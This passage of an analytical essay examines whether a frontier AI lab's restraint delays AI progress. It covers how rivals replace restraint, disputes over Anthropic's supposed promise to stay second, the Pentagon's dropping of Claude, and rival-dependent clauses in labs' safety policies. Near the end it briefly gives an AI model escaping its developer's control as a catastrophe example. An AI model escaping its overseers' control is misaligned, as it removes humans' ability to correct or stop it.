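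Gan assumes the labs are equally strong, however, and a lab with little chance of winning would make less difference. The result also depends on his assumption that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard when they all work at the same pace. If each extra lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each lab may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

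OpenAI rushed to launch ChatGPT, apparently because of rumours about Claude, when Anthropic was still tiny. This is a better reason to think that small labs can put pressure on large ones.

*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum post about Anthropic's flagship model of March 2024, argues that to release its next model three months early, OpenAI would most likely have cut safety tests or product work. It could hardly have cut training, because the new model had to beat Claude 3. The post also argues that Claude 3 probably didn't make OpenAI hurry at all, partly because it wasn't far ahead of what OpenAI already had. Separately, the post estimates that ideas OpenAI might have picked up from Claude 3 could have brought advanced AI forward by three months at worst.

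A trailing lab's restraint can also give the leader more time to be careful. Suppose the leader is two and a half months ahead and pauses for five months. The second lab then reaches the frontier first, two and a half months later than the leader would have without the pause. If the second lab had also slipped by three months, and nobody else was close, the leader would still get there first, five months late. The second lab's delay would have had no effect by itself, but it doubles the effect of the leader's pause. This depends on the leader using the extra time, and it might keep racing instead.

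A lab that trails the frontier can still have the most influence over when some AI milestones are reached. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more than four months behind the frontier, but it was the strongest open-weight model. That made Moonshot the leader if the worry is that people will run powerful models beyond any company's control. By withholding the weights, Moonshot could have delayed the date when people could run a model that capable themselves, until another developer released the weights of an equally good one. A pause at Anthropic or OpenAI would have affected that date only indirectly.

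A lab can also trail overall and lead in one field. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November and says the model ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had just taken first place on the same firm's general index. If Google is right, its restraint could matter more than Anthropic's to someone who fears AI that builds its own successors, because coding is a large part of that work.

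### Two labs level at the front

If two labs on fixed timetables would both reach the frontier in month 12 and only one pauses, the other still gets there on time. Each could therefore truthfully say that pausing alone would achieve nothing, even though a three-month pause by both would delay the frontier by three months.

Uncertainty weakens this excuse. If two labs would each take 12 months on average, a three-month pause by one of them delays the frontier by 1.3 months. The leader's pause in the three-lab race caused the same delay, because its two rivals had the same combined chance of success as a single 12-month lab. If the other lab also paused, the delay would grow by 1.7 months to the full three.

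OpenAI and Anthropic were close to this position in September 2026, when their best models tied on Artificial Analysis's index. That month, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race between the two companies to build systems that may be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he said (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

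Evenly matched rivals gain a lot by stopping together but have little protection if one of them cheats. Gan studies this problem for two countries that agree to pause. In his main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, which gives a stopped leader time to discover a secret programme and respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are exactly level, the agreement holds only if a cheater would have to get at least 6.9 months ahead to gain a decisive advantage. Labs in one country might be easier to inspect than rival governments, but they have the same problem.

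A leader can also create a level race by slowing down at the wrong time. In Gan's calibration, some rules that make the leading country safer raise the risk for the world, because they slow that country late in the takeoff period and let a racing follower catch up while models are very capable. One such rule makes labs wait before using new models for research. The result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the follower learns half as much about safety each month as the leader does. The danger would be smaller if the follower learned as much as the leader.

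### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

For a time, many people thought Anthropic's policy was to train models as good as anyone's for safety research, but to release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first. Such a policy would not delay the development of frontier models, since Anthropic would still build them, but it would delay public access whenever Anthropic was ahead.

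Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, understood Amodei to have committed the company "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had a similar impression after talking to Amodei in late October 2022. That description fitted Anthropic's conduct at the time, when it was holding back its first Claude, and the next year, when it released Claude 2, which was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

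When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, its *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) claimed that the model "sets a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding". In the launch post, Anthropic said that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

It wasn't clear at first whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. The discussion *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4* points out that Anthropic had mostly compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4, then a year old. OpenAI's newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had results, and Anthropic had acknowledged its higher scores in a footnote. One commenter tried the two models on 267 *New York Times* word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. But Opus did very well on a graduate-level science test that GPT-4 Turbo hadn't taken,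 and it took first place in Epoch AI's later index.

Some critics faulted Anthropic whether or not Opus beat its rivals, because it had either pushed the frontier after letting people believe it wouldn't or advertised the model misleadingly. They also quoted Anthropic's claim to investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That claim is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay second, although one commenter noted that a company could be far ahead in private and still release only its second-best model.

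Defenders replied that nobody could find a public promise. One Anthropic employee in the discussion said that before joining, he had never had the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. He had understood its strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for safety research. By 2024, Anthropic also had its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which limited its pace according to the quality of its safeguards, not what competitors had released. Critics answered that they had read this as an additional limit, since Anthropic never announced it was dropping the old one.

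In April, bhauth (2024) defended the release on different grounds in *Anthropic AI made the right call*. If OpenAI alone had the best model, bhauth argued, investors would expect large profits and give it a great deal of money. If several companies had similar products, investors couldn't tell who would win and would expect more competition, so each company would get less. A close follower would therefore slow the leader by reducing its funding. This is a reasonable argument about a single company's profits, but investors have since put enormous sums into several labs at once. Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion when it went public. Competition may have reduced OpenAI's share of the money, but the industry as a whole doesn't seem to have lacked funding.

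Many critics who replied to *Anthropic AI made the right call* objected mainly to Anthropic having gained money, staff and goodwill from a belief it never corrected, and less to the release itself. An Anthropic employee called the affair an honest miscommunication that had grown as people repeated it. A critic who had spoken to others about it offered to bet against that explanation.

The evidence best fits a real strategy that Anthropic later dropped, rather than a binding promise or a baseless rumour. People who spoke to Amodei separately came away with much the same idea, and the company acted accordingly until 2024. But nobody has produced a written commitment, and investors and supporters had good reason to want to hear one. Anthropic could have settled the matter by saying what its policy had been and when it changed, but it hadn't done so by the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which disappointed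 even some fairly sympathetic observers.

Keeping to the supposed policy would have modestly delayed the best public model. If Anthropic had held back Claude 3 Opus until OpenAI matched it, and OpenAI had kept to its own schedule, the public would have waited another 40 days for a model that good. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, the next two Anthropic models to take the lead, the waits would have been 84 and 86 days. All three waits could have been longer if Anthropic's launches had led competitors to release their models sooner.

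### Racing to the top from in front or behind

Anthropic's current case for leading rests on what Amodei calls the race to the top. His September essay described this as a middle way between not building AI and building it recklessly, with companies competing to be safe. In November, he added that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic is supposed to show that careful practices are possible and then let competition spread them. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may copy its practices when they lose staff or customers for not having them.

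He thinks this works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward "with more force". He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension, with many mistakes. He is more open about the trade-off than the company was in 2024, but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

The race with uncertain dates gives a rough idea of how much sooner AI arrives because the leader stays ahead. Suppose the leader slowed to the second lab's pace, so that it would take 18 months on average instead of 12. The first success by any lab would then come after 7.2 months on average instead of six, a delay of 1.2 months. The former leader would still have a 40% chance of being first, so it would remain relevant. Whether staying in front is worth giving up that delay depends on how much influence over safety the company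 would lose by dropping back.

Two of the clearest cases of Anthropic's influence suggest that it might not lose much of that influence without a clear lead. When it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, its best public model was well behind GPT-4, yet OpenAI later adopted a similar policy. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* argues that OpenAI probably would not have done so without Anthropic, although the evaluation group now called METR may have come up with the idea and could have influenced both. In September 2026, when the two companies were about level, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators within days. A lab far behind would probably have less influence, since it would be less attractive to the researchers and customers its rivals want.

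Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into racing, and he doesn't think spreading its safety practices justifies this, because he considers even the best of them badly inadequate. If he is right about the practices, copying them could do harm by making other labs feel safe. He also suspects some of Anthropic's influence is accidental. Job candidates may praise whatever they think will get them hired there, which would give other companies a false idea of what researchers care about.

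Amodei's defenders can fairly answer that inadequate safeguards are better than none, and that rivals would keep racing if Anthropic fell back. But they need to show that leading brings more influence than being a close second. Outsiders may soon have some evidence, because Anthropic warned investors in October that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches. If it does fall behind, outsiders can see whether other labs still copy its safety practices.

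## Which kinds of restraint are hardest for competitors to replace

How much delay a lab's restraint can cause depends on what the lab gives up as well as on its position relative to its rivals. A rival can sign a contract within hours of Anthropic turning it down, but it can't copy a training method it doesn't know about.

### Four tests

Four questions help to show how soon somebody else will do what a restrained lab leaves undone.

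- How many rivals can do it, and are willing to?
- How long would they need?
- Do they depend on the restrained lab for it?
- Does the restraint free chips, staff or customers that they can use?

The number of rivals and the time they need determine the lag, L. The follower shift, s, rises if rivals depend on the restrained lab and falls if they get its resources. L + s is the time until a rival takes the step the lab is holding back from. It is a better measure here than the replacement rate, R, because R depends on how long the lab holds back.

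Rivals' willingness to go ahead matters as much as their ability. In the race with uncertain dates, the average gap is 12 months if there is one rival that would take 12 months on average, and three months if there are four such rivals working independently. If three of the four also hold back, the average gap returns to 12 months.

### Declining a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a lab refusing a use of its models. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026, Claude was still the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, through a partnership with the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The other companies' models were available only on unclassified systems. A defence official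 told Defense One (2026) that a key reason was that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to deploy.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. The military had six months to phase Claude out.

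OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), and xAI had one at about the same time. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that by 1 May, eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, had signed agreements covering the classified networks.

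Moving the work took much longer. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products in use in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said about 90% of the work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 5 October, 220 days after the order and more than a month after its own deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

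Officials and outside sources disagree about when the most important work stopped using Claude. That work was in Maven, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence, where Claude helped to identify possible targets. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites BBC sources who said the department was still using Claude in the week before 5 October, including in operations against Iran. The date for Maven remains uncertain because the sources were mostly anonymous and Michael had an obvious reason to play down his department's dependence on a company it was fighting in court.

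Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The military also had to check that each replacement worked as expected. The quality of rival models had little to do with the delay. In February, an official conceded that rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)), but by September Michael was claiming that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT.

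The Pentagon depended heavily on Anthropic, but this dependence caused no delay because the Pentagon kept using Claude until the replacements were ready. If Anthropic had switched Claude off in February, some work might have stopped for months. Anthropic wanted to avoid that, and its chief executive said its priority was to make sure that forces in combat kept their tools.

Anthropic refused to permit two particular uses, and its spokesperson said neither related to current operations. It is clear from the news reports who took over the general work, but not whether any replacement model is now used for mass surveillance or to control weapons. So the refusal may have delayed these uses, or nobody may have been about to start them.

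Rivals differed over the terms. Before the break, a source told Axios that xAI had accepted all lawful uses at any classification level. OpenAI announced three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. It also claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the surveillance claim "misleading at best". OpenAI later amended the deal, and Altman admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

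If OpenAI's limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped spread a restriction to its largest competitor. That would have some value, but the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier that doesn't impose it.

The main reason this case may not be typical is that the Pentagon chose to drop Anthropic altogether. An ordinary customer might have accepted the two exceptions and kept Claude for everything else. Still, a customer will prepare for another such break after the first. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers on its networks, so it could replace any one of them much faster.

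### Delaying a product or withholding its weights

Rivals can also easily replace a delayed product, since they already have similar models and the means to sell them. Anthropic delayed its first Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026, and in both cases rivals offset part of the delay within about three months. Unauthorised users can also get access to a delayed model. According to Tech Trenches, one group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

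The best argument for delaying a product is that rivals hurry less when they have no launch to respond to, as probably happened in 2022. This benefit is likely smaller now that every leading lab knows what its competitors are selling.

Withheld model weights are harder for competitors to replace. OpenAI and Google also keep the weights of their best models private, though either could publish the weights of an equally good model at any time. Anyone who wants to run such a model without a company's supervision therefore has to wait for an open-weight developer to catch up, which has recently taken about four to eight months. Withholding weights also doesn't free any chips for those developers.

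Open-weight developers can distil a model whose weights are private, as long as its owner sells access to it. A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to catch up, so a lab that withholds its weights but stores them carelessly may gain very little time.

### What o1 gave away

OpenAI sold access to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, while trying to keep the method behind it secret. When it released the model on 12 September 2024, it didn't publish the training data, the details of the rewards or the full chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* lists two reasons OpenAI gave for hiding the reasoning. The company wanted the model to think about its safety rules without showing users forbidden information, and it wanted to protect its competitive advantage. Willison took the second reason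 to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning.

On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a description of how it had trained the model. It had already publicly previewed a reasoning model in November 2024.

OpenAI had already told competitors a good deal when it announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The announcement said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, that the process needed little data, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. The scores showed how much a rival could hope to gain, with o1 ranking in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems and doing better than people with PhDs on a set of science questions.

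The idea of letting a model think before answering predates o1. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* points out that Anthropic was already having Claude produce some reasoning that users couldn't see. Rivals learned from o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning made this work far better.

A simple example shows why that was valuable. Suppose a lab has five promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs three months to test each. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will find the right one after nine months on average. If it tests all five at once with a fifth of its compute on each, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, it needs about 6.7 months. If a competitor's product shows which idea works, it needs only three months. The demonstration alone therefore saves the lab roughly four to six months. If the competitor's full recipe would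 have shortened the remaining three months to two, keeping it secret delays the lab by only one month.

These numbers are invented, and the real history is harder to interpret. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it was already working in the right area. It might have built R1 without seeing o1, though probably later. Nobody outside the company knows how much o1's release changed its plans.

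The dates limit how much time OpenAI could have gained by hiding its method. Full publication in September could have brought R1 forward by at most 130 days, and in practice by less, because DeepSeek would still have had to train the model. If training and preparation took at least two months, secrecy delayed R1 by ten weeks at most. DeepSeek could easily have taken longer if OpenAI had said nothing and released nothing, but how long is unknown.

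A method stays secret only until someone else finds and publishes it. OpenAI's silence about how to train reasoning models could do much less to slow their spread after January 2025, when DeepSeek published an account that every developer could read.

Keeping secret that an approach works is harder for rivals to undo, because they may not know there is anything to look for. It is also harder for the lab, because it may have to withhold a product. OpenAI could hide its method and still sell o1, but to hide that the approach worked, it would have had to give up the product and perhaps tell investors less. Even then, rumours can alert rivals, as OpenAI's reaction to reports of the unreleased Claude suggests. The most serious objection is that several labs may be close to the same discovery, so secrecy might delay rivals by as little as a month.

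Secrecy about methods also harms safety, because outside researchers can learn less about why a model behaves as it does. Willison complained that hiding o1's reasoning was a big step backwards for people who build on these models. Secrecy also isn't always restraint, since a lab that keeps a method secret may use it to go faster itself. OpenAI openly wanted a competitive advantage when it hid o1's reasoning.

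### Training runs, chips and waiting periods

When a lab postpones a training run, rivals can benefit without changing what they do, but they overtake the lab only if the postponement lasts longer than its lead. Anthropic's six-week postponement is probably too short for that. Even so, Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, so a postponement can achieve very little even if it is hard for competitors to replace.

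A waiting period delays research just when a new model would speed it up. Rivals can't replace this directly either, but they can overtake the leader if the waits add up to more than its lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the later milestones by a few weeks over the whole takeoff period, which is probably less than its lead.

Rivals could more easily exploit the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants to make law if only one lab kept it. Suppose that lab leads by two and a half months and that Lifland's estimates describe its own delays. It would reach full automation of AI research about two months late and still be first. It would reach AI that can do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months late. A rival would already have that AI by then, which would cancel 29% to 50% of the delay. This is a good reason to apply a wait this long to every lab.

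The main objection to a waiting period is that a lab can fully comply and lose little, since its staff can continue capability research with the previous model. The wait does give researchers time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. Lifland also sees some value in practising waiting periods before they are needed.

Buying less compute would slow a lab for much longer than postponing one run, but it's also the restraint most likely to help rivals directly. Suppose the leader has 30% of the leading labs' chips and would reach some capability in 12 months, with the next lab two and a half months behind. The leader now gives up half its chips, and the other labs take them in proportion to what they already have. If doubling the pace of research still takes four times the compute, and if total compute doesn't grow, the results are:

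| What happens to the chips | Leader's own delay | Next lab arrives | Frontier delay | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals use them | 5 months | Month 13.2 | 1.2 months | 77% |
| Nobody uses them | 5 months | Month 14.5 | 2.5 months | 50% |

A lab that hands over its chips to rivals loses about half of the frontier delay it could have caused. The main evidence that rivals would take them is the scramble for computing power in 2026, when Anthropic rented a data centre that a competitor had built. A reasonable objection is that suppliers would eventually build less if a large customer cut its orders. That would delay later capabilities but would not affect chips already on their way.

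A lab can avoid much of this problem by still buying the chips but devoting fewer of them to making its models more capable. Lifland and his colleagues favour capping the compute that companies may use for AI research. A lab that adopted such a cap alone could use the rest of its compute for customers or safety work, and its competitors wouldn't get any extra chips.

### From hardest to easiest

The list below ranks kinds of restraint from hardest to easiest to replace, assuming that the lab is at or near the frontier and its rivals don't join in.

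| Rank | Restraint | Time until a rival does it | Basis for the ranking | Whether outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not revealing that an approach works | Unknown, perhaps over six months | Reasoning | No |
| 2 | Withholding model weights | 4 to 8 months | Evidence from open-weight releases | Yes |
| 3 | Keeping a method secret but selling the result | Up to 4 months | Evidence from one case, o1 and R1 | They can see that the lab is hiding something |
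| 4= | Keeping a new model out of AI research for a waiting period | 2 to 3 months | Evidence on the lag, reasoning about the response | Only with inside access |
| 4= | Postponing a training run | 2 to 3 months | Evidence on the lag, reasoning about the response | Only with inside access |
| 6 | Delaying a product | Up to 3 months in recent cases | Evidence from several cases | Yes, once the lab announces it |
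| 7 | Buying less compute | 1 to 3 months | Reasoning | Partly, from contracts and accounts |
| 8 | Declining a customer or use | Hours to sign, 7 months to switch fully | Evidence from one dispute | Yes |

Not revealing an approach is tentatively ranked as the hardest restraint to replace, but it belongs near the bottom if several labs are about to make the same discovery. Declining a customer ranks last because the Pentagon had a new supplier at once and never went without a model. It would rank much higher if the refusal took effect immediately and the customer had built its work around one lab.

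### Restraint that nobody can see

Rivals can't follow an example they don't know about. Amodei says job candidates spread Anthropic's practices to other companies, but candidates can only mention practices they have heard of. Anthropic's restraint in the Pentagon dispute was easy for rivals to replace, but it was widely known. In the week after the ban, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, and OpenAI was soon defending its own red lines in public. A secret decision not to use a training method probably couldn't have had such an effect.

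A lab can't easily solve this by announcing that it has found a powerful new method and won't use it, because rivals will then know that such a method exists and start looking for it.

Postponed runs and waiting periods give a rival no reason to slow down if it can't tell whether they are happening. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone checks its 14-day wait or records which jobs use the new model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the August 2026 pauses as a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

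Withholding model weights is an exception to this trade-off. Anyone can see that a lab hasn't published its weights, and rivals take months to make up for it. But withholding them also protects the lab's income, so it is weak evidence of caution.

Evaluators inside the labs could make some hidden restraint visible. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. Without publishing any methods, they could confirm when a training run started, or that nobody used a new model for capability research during its first 14 days. But they would need permission to report what they found. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in 2026, and according to Tech Trenches, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

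## How labs make their own safety rules depend on rivals

Several labs' safety rules reflect the argument that if one lab doesn't build a model, another will. These rules usually set out which safeguards a model needs before the company releases it or trains a stronger one. Some let the company weaken those safeguards, or go ahead without them, if competitors do. But a rule that depends on rivals can also commit a company to hold back, as OpenAI's earliest such rule does.

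### OpenAI and Google

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

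If a follower joins the leader instead of chasing it, the leader can slow down without losing first place. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is likely to succeed, so it can easily find a reason to keep competing. OpenAI and Anthropic were still close competitors in late 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for models that could cause severe harm, lets the company weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.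 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

Staying more protective than the rival prevents two labs from repeatedly undercutting each other. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. If OpenAI dropped to 60%, the rival couldn't use a copy of the same clause to go lower, because OpenAI would still be more careful. But OpenAI would have lowered its safeguards most of the way to the level of one careless competitor. The condition about overall risk should forbid a drop that adds much danger, though OpenAI itself judges how much danger a drop adds.

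The clause may not last. OpenAI still applied the framework to Astra on 1 September 2026, but two weeks earlier it had said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's condition is broader. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A competitor that lacked similar rules would give Google a reason to hold off on adopting the safeguards, even if that competitor had released nothing dangerous.

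### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the firmest promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements for them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI commentary by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

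But even the early versions of Anthropic's policy had exceptions. The 2023 version made one for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

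In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who took significant responsibility for the 2026 rewrite pointed to these exceptions, but conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that this was the company's fault. One commenter quoted an earlier description of such policies, in which a lab would delay "if needed" until its safeguards were ready, and thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Both sides have a point, because the exceptions existed but were less prominent than the promise.

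Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises, for example, to maintain its existing protections on models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. But it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admits that this hasn't happened yet.

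Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **If Anthropic is in the lead:** it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If competitors are careful:** it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.
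- **If a competitor has a better safeguard:** it will make a significant effort to match the safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity. In July, it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that the company may be near the threshold. But the estimate was for "well specified tasks", according to WPXI, and Anthropic decides for itself when a model qualifies.

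The three commitments remained in place through four revisions between April and July 2026. In the latest, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. It presented its November decision to postpone pretraining as voluntary. More changes may follow, since Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

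### A lab with a two-month lead

Suppose Anthropic has just finished a model, expects its closest rival to match it in two months, and can't make a strong argument that the model is safe. If the model isn't highly capable, Appendix A doesn't require any delay, though Anthropic must still keep up its fixed protections and report on the risks.

For a highly capable model, Anthropic's policy requires a delay if the company has a "significant" lead and no competitor will "soon" have such a model, but it doesn't define either word in months. A two-month lead, which is fairly typical among American labs, could count as significant, but a rival two months behind could also count as arriving soon, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have to delay.

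| Period | If Anthropic treats two months as a significant lead | If Anthropic thinks the rival will arrive soon |
|---|---|---|
| First month | It must delay until it can make a strong safety argument | It must delay only if all close competitors can make such an argument and its own risk reduction is worse than theirs |
| Second month | It must keep delaying until it no longer considers its lead, now a month or less, significant | As in the first month |
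| After the lead is gone | It must delay only if all close competitors can make a strong safety argument and its own risk reduction is worse than theirs | As in the first month |

If the rival turns out to be careless, Anthropic can therefore release its unsafe model once the lead is gone, and perhaps earlier.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway, they also need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees. In its risk report, the company must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little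 to the risk from other companies' models.

These checks are useful, but no outsider has a veto, and a two-month lead could be over before outsiders knew about it. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it recognises that it is already using a much riskier model internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. When the policy requires external reviewers, they get another 30 days to comment on a risk report.

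It is also hard for a lab to tell whether it has the lead, since a rival may have an equally good model that it hasn't released. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which commitment applies. It must delay only when it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so when it is uncertain, it is usually free to go ahead.

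The commitment to delay while in the lead makes sense as a rule about timing. If Anthropic leads by two months and considers a lead of less than a month insignificant, it will stop waiting after one month. The rival is still a month away, so the frontier is delayed by a month and the replacement rate is zero. Anthropic has promised to pause only while rivals can't cancel the delay by going first. But the model may be no safer after that month.

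### The case for following rivals

The main argument for these clauses is that once a rival has caught up, a lab that keeps waiting no longer delays the first dangerous model. If the rival is careless, a longer pause also shifts customers, revenue and perhaps influence over regulation to the company less likely to use them well.

Another argument for rules that depend on rivals is that they are more honest. If Anthropic would have abandoned an unconditional pause as soon as a competitor overtook it, its old promise to pause falsely reassured the public. Governments can plan better around a weaker promise that the company will keep.

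The main crux is how much danger a second unsafe model adds. If a competitor's model readily gives out instructions for a weapon, a second model that does the same may add little danger, because anyone who wants the instructions can already get them. But suppose the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, and each model has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that way. One model creates a 10% risk and two create a 19% risk, so the second adds almost as much as the first.

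The argument that rivals will do it anyway is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Yet Anthropic's first two commitments apply to models that greatly speed up AI research, where loss of control is one of the main worries. A competitor already having such a model is not nearly enough evidence that one more would add only a small risk.

### How the claim can make itself true

If two equally capable labs will each delay only with a clear lead, both will go ahead, because neither has one. Each can truthfully say that the other would have continued without it, but that is partly because the other lab has the same rule.

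If both labs instead keep strong safeguards until a competitor drops its own, both can stay careful indefinitely. Each lab's behaviour depends on the other's in both cases, but the default differs. OpenAI's clause defaults to caution, because OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released something dangerous before weakening a safeguard. Anthropic's appendix leaves Anthropic free to proceed when it lacks clear evidence about its rivals. The labs usually know little about each other, so the default largely decides what happens.

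Even a lab whose rules start from caution can loosen them by mistake. Suppose each of three labs independently has a 10% chance each year of wrongly concluding that a competitor has weakened its safeguards. The chance that at least one lab makes this mistake is about 27%, and if it responds by weakening its own safeguards, the other two have a real reason to do the same. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts and announce any change makes such a mistake less likely, since the accused competitor would have a chance to object.

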